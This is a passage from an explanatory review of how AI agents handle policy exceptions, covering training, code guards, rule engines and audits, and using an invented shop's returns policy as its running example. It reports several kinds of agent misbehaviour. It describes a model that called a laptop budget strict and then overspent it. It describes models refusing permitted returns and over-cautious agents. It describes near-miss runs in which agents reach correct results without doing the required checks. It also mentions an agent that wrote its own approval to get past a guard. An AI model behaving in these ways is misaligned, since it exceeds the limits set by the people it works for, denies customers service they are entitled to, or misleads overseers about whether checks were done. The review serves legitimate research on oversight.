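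None of the studies above measured how often a model follows these cues. Mohammadi and Setiawan gave their models fixed text and no way to fetch more, so the only cautious response was to decline. An agent with a search tool can do better by looking for the missing text, but a test that scores only abstention would not measure this.

### Training the policy into the model

Another approach is to train the model on the rules, so that it depends less on what a search returns. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2024 deliberative alignment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave safety categories and their specifications to a model without safety training, then used its reasoning as training data. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the aim as teaching a model to identify the relevant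 policies and reason over them. Others have since trained weaker models on reasoning written by stronger ones.

If a model sees only one category's rules when it writes its reasoning about an example, that reasoning can't include an exception filed under another category. Training on it would then teach the model to decide from only part of the specification. A developer can reduce this risk by including examples that need clauses from two categories.

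Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, went further and tried to remove the policy from the prompt. After training, the prompt contains only an identifier for the policy, and the model has to recall the rules. This shortened prompts by up to 97.3% in their tests. They wanted to save computation because, they report, some companies' policies already run to about 50,000 tokens.

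Rules with nested conditions were the hardest, even for models that had the policy in the prompt. In the largest setting, with 12 kinds of task, Qwen3-32B succeeded 71% of the time when each value depended on one level of "if" and "else", 25% with two levels, and 11% with three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 47% to zero. The invented shop's policy also has three levels (late, member, clearance), but it covers only one kind of task, and the models tested are older.

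Training on complete examples of correct work also became less effective as the nesting got deeper. Liu and colleagues therefore had a model sort each policy's rules by type and write paraphrases and questions with answers for all of them. For complex conditions, the model also wrote simulated cases that depended on those conditions. Adding this training material raised Qwen3-32B's results by up to 41% when examples were scarce and by up to 22% on complex policies.

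If this works, no search can return the rule without its exception. But the model may still recall the rule and forget the exception, and an investigator can't read its memory as they could a saved context. A shop that changes its members' period has to retrain the model or put a correction in the prompt. And if the software supplies the wrong identifier, the model will apply the wrong policy.

### Rules that the training left out

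Training can also make a model ignore an exception that is in its context. Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to manage purchases whose justification can change. For example, if a supplier's certificate turns out to be invalid, the agent should withdraw the actions that relied on it. In effect, this rule has an exception, because an action should still go ahead if the policy lists another set of conditions that would support it and those conditions still hold.

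The original training cases included no actions with alternative support. Every training and test prompt contained the full policy and a worked example of this exception. The trained model still wrongly withdrew 26 of the 34 actions that had alternative support. Abouzahra then trained three more versions on cases that included such actions, and each made this error at most once.

Another rule appeared in neither set of training cases. It banned certain combinations of actions and required the agent to scale down the last action in each one.

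| Model | Actions wrongly withdrawn, of 34 | Combinations handled correctly, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no extra training | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 0 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original cases | 26 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, cases with alternatives (three versions) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |

The models without extra training almost never withdrew anything, so their zeros don't show that they understood the exception. Their results on combinations are more informative, and the larger of these models did far better there than the trained models. In a second set of 21 combinations, even the 3B model without extra training got 15 right, while its trained versions got between zero and six.

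Overall, the trained models agreed with the correct decisions 77% to 92% of the time, compared with 45% to 63% for the other models. An operator who checked only overall agreement would have missed both failures.

Abouzahra trained each version once, and the second set of cases differed from the first in several ways, so the missing examples may not be the whole explanation. The untrained models also ran at lower numerical precision. Still, the pattern should concern a shop that wants to train an agent on its past returns. If almost all the late returns in its records were refused, the agent may learn to refuse late returns even when the members' clause is in its context.

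In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) built training data that makes such shortcuts harder to learn. They trained small models to check whether a user's message complies with each policy on a list. For every category of harmful content, they generated several policies with different scopes, some of which deliberately didn't overlap. A model that learned only the category and ignored the scope would misapply some of these policies.

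The training examples also include reasoning that states what a policy covers before judging the message. A larger model then scores the reasoning from 1 to 5, and this score, $Q$, changes the reward for a correct verdict:

$$\text{multiplier} = 1 + 0.25\,(Q - 3)$$

If the reasoning corrects a verdict that the model would otherwise have got wrong, the basic reward is 1.5. The multiplier turns that into 0.75 for the worst reasoning and 2.25 for the best. Good reasoning never reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict, so a model can't gain by arguing well for one.

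Adding the score raised F1 from 78.1 to 80.0 on policies from categories that the training hadn't covered. The model also reasoned about 37% of the policies instead of 25%, so the gain may come from reasoning more often rather than reasoning better. Kazemi Rad and colleagues gave the model each policy in full, so this training doesn't reward it for detecting that a clause may be missing. A developer could remove clauses from some policies and reward the model for requesting the rest.

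### Verdicts or explanations

Some researchers have trained models to make exceptions that nobody wrote down. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) compared models with 303 people in the United States on ten everyday scenarios. In one, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt was torn when it arrived. Most people (72.7%) would accept the return, but models usually refused. In another, a friend has asked for flour costing no more than $10, but it costs $10.01. Most people (92.3%) would buy it, but models again usually refused.

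DiSorbo and colleagues then trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on either the humans' yes-or-no verdicts or their full explanations. They measured the gap between each model's refusal rate and the human rate in each situation, then averaged the gaps.

| Training | GPT-4o, average gap | Gemini 2.5 Flash, average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| Verdicts | 29.3 points | 16.2 points |
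| Explanations | 15.9 points | 21.9 points |
| Explanations from a different scenario | 23.6 points | 15.8 points |

Explanations worked much better than verdicts for GPT-4o, even though it was trained on only 50 explanations per scenario and 303 verdicts. For Gemini, which was trained on 303 of each, verdicts worked slightly better. The GPT-4o averages also cover slightly different sets of scenarios. So the results support training on human judgements but don't show that explanations are generally better than verdicts.

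Asking a model to reason step by step helped much less, reducing the gap for GPT-4o-mini from 45.3 to 40.6 points. In *From Literal to Liberal*, Khan (2025) tried a more detailed prompt that told GPT-4o to identify the user's goal, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the results of following and breaking it. With this prompt, the model gave the answer Khan had chosen in advance in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 for a plain question and 15 for step-by-step reasoning. The three-scenario improvement over the plain question could easily be due to chance.

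One of Khan's successes also shows the danger. The agent had a budget of $1,500 for a laptop that cost $1,501.50. In its reasoning, the model called the budget "strict", then classified it as a soft guideline and bought the laptop. Most managers would probably forgive this, but the model decided on its own to break a limit it had just recognised as strict.

These experiments test a different skill from finding a hidden exception, because the model has the whole rule and must judge whether to depart from it. When a member returns a kettle on day 60, the shop has already decided how to handle the return, and the agent needs to find that decision. A more lenient agent might accept the kettle without looking for the members' clause, but it would be right only by luck, and it might just as easily accept the member's clearance goods, which the policy excludes. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge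 that strictness may be preferable where exceptions have legal or wider consequences.

### Learning exceptions that nobody wrote down

Choi and colleagues built PolicyBank, a system that learns unwritten exceptions from corrections during testing. After each task, a second model reviews the agent's actions and the tester's feedback, then adds or revises an entry in a written memory that the agent consults in later tasks.

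The tests used airline tasks where the correct answer differs from the written policy. After each original task, the agent faced up to three variations that depended on the same unwritten rule. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results on the variations.

| Feedback after each task | Passed a single run | Passed all of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
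| A clarification of the policy written by a person | 90% | 87% |

Explanations clearly help here, because an agent that sees only "fail" can't tell which of its rules was wrong. Results were more modest when the agent had to be right all four times, which is closer to what a shop needs.

The agent also learned one exception too broadly. The written policy gave customers with travel insurance a full refund if they cancelled for health or weather reasons. After a tester's correction, the memory entry covered other reasons too, and the agent allowed a voluntary cancellation that wasn't eligible. A later correction limited the entry to unforeseen reasons. A shop using this method would need to test each new exception on cases just outside it before applying it to real customers.

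Feedback can also be wrong. Choi and colleagues took their unwritten rules from places where the benchmark's answers contradicted its policy. Other people had treated these contradictions as mistakes in the answers. An agent that learns from corrections can't tell a real unwritten exception from a tester's error. It could also mistake a written exception for an unwritten one. If a tester says only that the agent should have accepted the member's kettle, the agent may record in its memory that members can return anything for a year. It should first search the full policy for a clause that explains the correction, which in this case would also lead it to the rule about clearance goods.

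### Whether reasons help

Giving a model the reason for a rule could help it notice when the rule may not apply. Suppose the shop explains that it refuses late returns because it can't resell old stock. An agent might then suspect that large appliances, which stay on sale for years, have a longer limit. But it couldn't infer from this reason that members get a year, because that exception exists to reward loyalty. On Finkelstein's account, true exceptions come from purposes other than the rule's own, so a model often won't be able to infer them from the reason for the rule.

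The same reason could lead the agent to invent an exception. A sealed kettle that is still on sale can be resold on day 31, so refusing the return doesn't serve the stated purpose. The shop may still want a fixed limit, because staff and customers can apply one without argument. SafePyramid has shown that models apply written exceptions whose conditions aren't met, and an agent that can also create its own has more ways to make mistakes. It is safer to let the agent use reasons to decide when to read further or ask a person, but not to override the rule.

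The best evidence here that giving reasons helps is the GPT-4o result in the study by DiSorbo and colleagues, but Gemini's results went the other way. The evidence is also indirect, because the explanations were people's reasons for particular decisions, not a company's reasons for its rules.

Too much caution also makes agents less useful. In Abouzahra's tests, Qwen2.5-7B without extra training proposed a forbidden action in 45% of one set of scenarios, compared with 93% for the 3B model. But it asked for verification or declined more often, and it scored 1.63 for useful work, compared with 2.49 for the 3B model. Joren and colleagues found that training Mistral 3 to abstain could make it abstain more often, but it then gave fewer correct answers. Rewarding only caution is likely to produce an agent that asks too many questions.

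### Three versions of the same case

A useful test has to reward an agent for finding a missing exception, but not for always searching. One way is to give it the same case with three versions of the policy. In the case of the member who returns an ordinary kettle on day 60, the agent always has the purchase date, the membership and the product class, and only the policy text changes. The agent can open other sections, ask a person, accept the return or refuse it.

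| Version | Policy text | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | All three sentences, marked as complete | Accepts at once |
| Excerpt with a cue | "The shop refuses returns after 30 days, except as stated in section 9" | Opens section 9, then accepts |
| Excerpt without a cue | "The shop refuses returns after 30 days" | Opens the policy, then accepts |

The evaluator records three measures separately. Correct action is the share of runs that end in the right decision. When the agent is given only an excerpt, looking further is the share of runs in which it opens the missing text before deciding. When the agent is given the full policy, needless delay is the share of runs in which it still opens more documents or asks someone.

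Setiawan's measure of needless abstention counts only questions that the model answers correctly when it has good evidence. The evaluator can likewise keep only the cases that the agent decides correctly with the full policy and no other tools, so that a difficult policy can't excuse needless delay.

Suppose a hypothetical agent looks further in 90% of runs with a cue and 10% of runs without one, and causes needless delay in 5%. Its operator should add cues to every chunk, since the agent responds to them. Another agent looks further in 95% of runs on excerpts with or without a cue, but also in 80% of runs with the full policy. It would make more correct decisions on the excerpts, but it hasn't learned to tell when it needs to search.

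When the excerpt has no cue that conditions are missing, an agent that refuses at once isn't reasoning badly, because the same sentence could be another shop's whole policy. Whether the agent should look further depends on how much effort reading on takes, as calculated earlier. A developer who penalises every immediate refusal in this version will train the agent to search every time.

The set also needs cases with different answers. If every example involved a member returning a kettle, an agent could pass by accepting everything. Adding clearance goods and non-members fixes this, as long as the correct answer is to refuse about half of the returns. Section 9 should sometimes contain an exception that doesn't apply to the customer. Otherwise, the agent may learn that the word "except" means it should accept.

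Abouzahra's results suggest two further precautions for training. The developer should leave some kinds of exception, such as product recalls, out of the training cases and use them only for testing. The developer should also run the original model on the same test at the same numerical precision, and compare the two models on each kind of exception separately. The average score could improve even if the trained agent gets worse at the kinds left out of training.

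## Checking conditions in code before an agent acts

Training and better prompts make an agent more likely to check a condition, but can't guarantee it. For some actions, an operator can put the check in a guard, a program outside the model that tests a proposed action against coded rules before it runs. If the invented shop's agent tries to accept a member's return of clearance goods on day 60, the guard looks up the goods and blocks the call, whatever the agent has read. But a guard applies only the exceptions that someone coded into it, so a guard written by someone who saw only part of the policy can do just as much damage as an agent that saw only part of it.

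### From the returns policy to a guard

The author first writes each rule as a condition that includes its exceptions. For goods returned within a year, the shop's policy becomes the formula given earlier: refuse if the return is late, unless the customer is a member and the goods aren't clearance. The author then lists the facts the formula requires and where to find them. The purchase date is in the order, membership is in the customer's account, and clearance status is in the product record. This step often exposes gaps in the policy. The shop's three sentences don't specify whether the customer must be a member on the day of purchase or on the day of return, and the program can't check membership until that is settled.

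When the agent proposes a decision, the guard fetches the facts and evaluates the formula. It then allows the call, blocks it, or asks for what is missing. A fact that nobody has looked up needs its own value, "unknown", because treating it as false causes errors in both directions. A program that reads unknown membership as "not a member" wrongly refuses members, and one that reads unknown clearance status as "not clearance" wrongly accepts clearance goods. With the third value, the guard does the following on day 60:

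| Customer | Clearance | Not clearance | Clearance status unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Refuse | Accept | Look up the goods |
| Not a member | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Membership unknown | Refuse | Look up the account | Look up either one first |

The guard can sometimes decide with a fact missing. The shop refuses a non-member's late return whether or not the goods are clearance, so the guard doesn't need to look that up. If a necessary lookup fails, the guard can pass the case to a person. But the guard can only treat a fact as "unknown" if the formula mentions it. If the author never saw the sentence about members, the formula doesn't mention membership, and the guard won't look it up.

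The form of a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes software that turns a written policy into guards. If a rule allows a payment only when a manager has approved it, a missing approval record blocks the payment, but if a rule forbids returns of clearance goods, a missing clearance status lets the return through. The software therefore writes rules about approvals and confirmations in the first form, as preconditions, where it can. It also takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't get past a guard by writing its own statement of approval, as one did in the simulated inbox.

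Most guards run only when the agent calls a tool that changes something. An agent that wrongly refuses a member usually replies that the limit is 30 days without calling such a tool, so the guard never runs. The shop could fix this by requiring the agent to call a return-decision tool before it approves or refuses a return.

### Right results without the required check

A guard's code shows which facts a decision depends on, so an evaluator can also use it to test whether an agent looked up those facts. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with guards from ToolGuard, a system developed at IBM. ToolGuard has a model write a Python guard for each tool, along with tests that the code must pass. If an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, the guard fetches the reservation and reads its timestamp before the cancellation can run.

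Benchmarks usually compare the final state of the database with the correct one. Suppose a customer says she booked this morning, and the agent cancels the booking without checking. If she told the truth, the database looks the same as it would have after a proper check, so the agent passes. But the agent would also cancel an old booking for a customer who lied. Rabinovich and colleagues call a correct result reached without the required check a near-miss.

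Their software replays each finished run. Wherever the agent changed a record, the software runs the guard and notes which lookups the guard makes. It then searches the earlier part of the run for the same lookup, or another that returned the same information, and reports a near-miss if it finds neither. Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times.

| Model | Runs that changed a record, of 200 | Near-misses among those runs |
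|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 8.4% |

GPT-5-chat had the lowest rate of policy violations but the highest rate of near-misses, so counting violations alone would have made it look the most careful of the six models.

The near-miss rates depend on choices made in the study. Agents most often skipped checking whether a new flight was available, and Rabinovich and colleagues had added the tool for that check to the benchmark themselves. The code that searches each run also has to recognise every equivalent lookup. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched one researcher's labels on all of about 400 runs and gave a rate of 7%. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex gave a rate of 17% to 20% for the same runs because it missed many lookups.

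These agents had the airline's policy in their prompts, so they didn't skip the checks because they saw only part of it. But an agent that had never seen the precondition would leave the same record, so an investigator would need the rerun test to distinguish the two cases.

### Actions left out and actions that go too far

A guard that only blocks calls can't supply an action the agent forgot. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes a checker for in-car assistants that works out which required actions are missing. One rule in the test policy requires the assistant, when it turns on the air conditioning, to close every window more than 20% open. A model compiles this rule into a lookup (each window's position), a threshold (20%) and a remedy (closing the window).

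Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are 0% and 10% open. If the agent proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the checker sends the proposal back with two added calls, one to close each front window. If the agent hasn't looked up the window positions, the checker holds the proposal until the agent has done so.

A "mirror check" catches the opposite error. The condition exempts the rear windows because they are below the threshold, so the checker flags a command that closes all four windows. In the shop, a similar check would catch an agent that applied the members' period to a whole order that included some clearance goods.

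The checker also estimates the car's state after the proposed actions. If the agent proposes opening every window to 50% with the air conditioning on, the checker flags the problem before any window moves. When the checker can't predict an action's effect, it marks the affected values as unknown.

Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three tries at each, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent.

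| Measure | Organisers' baseline | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single try | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Tasks passed at least once | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Tasks passed all three times | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Tokens per try | 82,000 | 362,000 |
| Time per turn | 3.2 seconds | 19.2 seconds |

The number of tasks passed all three times rose by one. The study doesn't name the baseline's model or test the mirror check separately, so we can't tell how much any one check contributed. Bouchekir and colleagues note that the checks do nothing when no compiled rule covers the task.

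One of the checks could help prevent wrongful refusals. Before the agent tells the driver that something can't be done, the checker requires it to look up the information that would answer the request. The shop could likewise hold any refusal until the agent has looked up the customer's membership.

### Guiding the agent through a procedure

A check that runs just before an agent changes a record may come too late when a policy sets the order of steps, because the agent may have skipped a step much earlier. For example, a telecom agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which phone setting to change, and then confirm that the change worked. The agent may do all this without changing a company record, in which case the check would never run.

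In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had GPT-5.4 turn each τ²-bench policy into a flow chart and checked the charts by hand. Before each reply to the customer, a second model reads the conversation, finds the first unfinished step and prompts the agent to do it. The second model accepts a fact about eligibility only if a tool result confirms it. Ordinary code stores the agent's position in the flow chart, so the position doesn't depend on either model's memory. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 passed in all four runs.

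| Domain | Without guidance | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 61.4% |

The average rose from 42% to 62%, mostly because of telecom. Just over half of the telecom policy's requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with fewer than 5% in the other two domains. The retail gain could easily be due to chance.

On a smaller set of retail tasks, an agent with the flow chart in its prompt passed 35.0%, an agent without it passed 57.5%, and the full system passed 72.5%. The separate model and the stored position therefore seem essential.

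PolicyGuide costs between $0.34 and $0.56 per conversation and makes conversations take more than five times as long. It is also less strict than a guard. After each customer message, it removes the agent's first unauthorised change, but if the agent tries again straight away, the change goes through. An operator who uses it for deletions or payments would still need a guard that keeps blocking repeated attempts.

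### What a rule engine can guarantee

Barring software bugs, code correctly applies the rules it contains. Simpson and colleagues, who tested models on nested exceptions, designed their rule engine to rely on this. Their company, Aethis, is piloting the engine in UK immigration, where it prepares evaluations for solicitors to review.

The system works at three levels. It finds the source text, a language model turns that text into rules, and a solver executes the rules on the facts of a case. If requirement $A$ has an exemption $B$, which $C$ can cancel, and $D$ overrides everything, the applicant passes when

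$$A \lor (B \land \lnot C) \lor D$$

The solver evaluates each route separately, so it can't make an exemption for experience depend on age, as several models did. It always gives the same answer for the same rules and facts, even after a language model update.

Simpson and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only execution. Suppose the search for source text misses the shop's page about members. The model then writes "refuse if late", and the engine refuses every member who returns ordinary goods on day 60. An agent that searches the policy again for each customer would find the exception some of the time, but the engine will keep refusing these members until someone corrects the rule.

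To catch such errors, subject experts write test cases, each with an expected result of eligible, ineligible or undetermined. The rules must pass these tests before use and after every revision. An expert who knew about the members' period would probably include a case involving a member, and the rule "refuse if late" would fail it. An expert who worked from the same incomplete text as the model would probably leave that case out, so test cases should come from the full policy or from past decisions.

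The engine also needs correct facts. In one test on 94 questions about hearsay evidence, a model supplied the facts of each case and the engine applied the rules. With the same rules, accuracy was 90.4% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the facts and 86.2% when Claude Opus 4.7 did. Both models did worse when they answered directly, with Sonnet scoring 76.6% and Opus 83.0%. Simpson and colleagues had used these questions while developing the rules, which may have raised the engine's scores.

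### Checking runs after the event

A guard can't apply an exception that its operator hasn't discovered. If the shop learns in June that its guard lacks the members' exception, it will want to find every member the agent has wrongly refused since January. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to do this without rereading every session for every new policy. A model reads each finished session once and writes a ledger, a factual account of what the agent did, without information about which policies the operator will check later. Another model call then compares the ledger with each new policy.

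Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on 900 runs from three benchmarks, using the same small model to read either the ledgers or the full records. They measured how reliably the model gave higher suspicion scores to runs that broke a policy than to runs that didn't. The model did clearly better with the ledgers on four of eight sets of policies, and the other four showed no clear difference. On the benchmark with the longest runs, checking one run against eight policies took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without one.

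A ledger can leave out a fact, just as a summary can leave out a condition, and every later check then lacks that fact. When an action involved a recipient, an amount or a file, the best kind of ledger recorded that detail with the action 71% of the time. Ledgers did worse than full records when the evidence was in long command outputs or message content. The shop's ledgers would need to record membership and clearance status even if nobody yet knew they mattered, and the shop should keep the original records too.

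The code behind an audit can also be wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues used scripts to label which runs had broken each policy. On τ-bench, the script matched each tool call to its result by ID number, but most runs reused ID numbers, so the script paired some completed actions with unrelated results. Correcting this raised the count of runs that broke a $100 spending limit from 64 to 79, and five other counts rose by one to seven.

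They found the error by coding every rule a second time, working only from the policy's wording. An operator could check a guard the same way, using a second author who hasn't seen the first version.

### Errors in translation

The most serious objection to guards is that a language model usually writes the rules and can drop a condition. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that its own translation system repeatedly lost qualifiers and had trouble with nested exceptions and scope conditions set elsewhere in the document.

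*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) measured how accurately 714 sentences about who may use which records were turned into coded rules. The rules were faithful to 95.7% of the sentences, and four of the 31 errors were dropped conditions. To find errors, the software rewrote each rule in English and a model compared it with the original sentence. Together with a few simple checks, this caught 26 of the 31 errors, and a person had to review only 10.5% of the sentences. But the model was given only the original sentence and the two before it, so it would approve a rule that left out an exception stated on another page.

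A condition can also disappear after a correct translation. The enforcement software in this study couldn't represent conditions, so 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) applied more widely than the text allowed. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter version that withholds those permissions and leaves the conditions for another program to check.

Another remedy is to have several models translate the same text into code and compare the results. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), eight models coded an exception for biometric data in law enforcement. Four exempted any such use, and four exempted it only if the data had been lawfully acquired. But the comparison can't detect an error that all the models share, so it wouldn't reveal an exception missing from the excerpt they all received.

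An operator therefore also needs to check that every requirement in the policy has a coded rule. The software in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) numbers the requirements and links each one to its rules, so a requirement with no rule is easy to spot. The numbering has to start from the full policy, or this check will miss any clauses that were left out.

Some faulty rules are easier to find because they can't work at all. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules from an airline policy and 13% of those from a retail policy. One candidate blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the tools that identify customers. Simple code can find such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools, and it may be more reliable than a model's review. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), automatic checks found every structural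 fault the researchers had planted. Model reviewers often missed rules that could never apply, noticing one in only two or three of ten sets of 64 rules.

### Open-ended conditions, upkeep and blocked requests

Code works best when a condition depends on a recorded fact. "Bought within the last year" is easy to check, but "returned in reasonable condition" requires judgement. Experts may code such terms differently. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites an earlier study in which legally trained coders disagreed about the Australian Copyright Act unless they first agreed on its key terms. The in-car checker had a similar limit, because it could confirm that the agent had asked the driver a question but not whether it needed to. A guard can still check the purchase date, mark the condition of the goods as unknown and pass that one question to a person.

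The operator has to update the guard whenever the policy changes. If the shop announces a recall but nobody updates the guard, it will keep refusing the recalled heaters after day 30. Storing the source sentence with each rule, as Yu and colleagues do, lets the operator see which rules to revise when a sentence changes. A new sentence has no rule yet, so the operator also has to repeat the coverage check.

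Guards can also block requests that the policy allows. Kang and colleagues compared ToolGuard with their own system on the airline tasks.

| Single-run success | Forbidden changes | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% |

ToolGuard prevented more forbidden changes but halved the success rate on permitted ones. PolicyGuide improved both, probably because it alerts the agent to the missing step before the agent tries the change. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests with malicious instructions, a broader rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 attempts to none, but success on ordinary tasks fell more sharply than with ToolGuard, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

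Replaying old sessions can reveal many of these problems before a guard goes live. One telecom policy requires agents to confirm that a bill is overdue before they request payment. Software by Yu and colleagues turned this into a rule banning payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in recorded sessions that the agent had completed successfully without a guard. After such screening, their guards cut the share of record changes that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent also completed tasks more consistently. The starting figure is 36.8% on a looser reading of when the agent needs the customer's confirmation.

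Old sessions are a poor test of whether a guard is missing an exception. If the unguarded agent also lacked the exception for members, its records will contain few accepted returns from members after day 30, so a guard that refuses all such returns will seem to work well.

### Which actions justify the cost

A coded guard takes microseconds to run, so nearly all of its cost is in writing and maintaining it. A second model costs money in every conversation. Suppose PolicyGuide costs $0.40 per conversation, the agent would otherwise make a harmful error in 1% of conversations, and the guide prevents half of those errors. The shop then spends $80 over 200 conversations to prevent one error. That is worthwhile if a typical error loses an $899 washing machine, but not if it loses a $20 kettle.

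Coded guards best suit actions that are hard to undo and whose conditions are in a record, such as deleting data, sending money or emailing private information outside a company. A guard on an email-deletion tool could require the user's recorded approval for each batch. Compaction couldn't remove that requirement, because the requirement would never have been in the agent's context. But the guard would have to be in place before the session, since it couldn't enforce an instruction given only in the chat.

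For actions that are easy to reverse, such as adding a label to an email, it usually makes more sense to let the agent act and check a sample of runs later. Refusals are harder to classify. They are easy to reverse if the customer complains, but many customers won't, and the agent can wrongly refuse without making a tool call. A shop that handles thousands of late returns a month could justify a return-decision tool with all three sentences of its policy coded in, while a shop that handles only a few would do better to have a person read the policy before refusing anyone.
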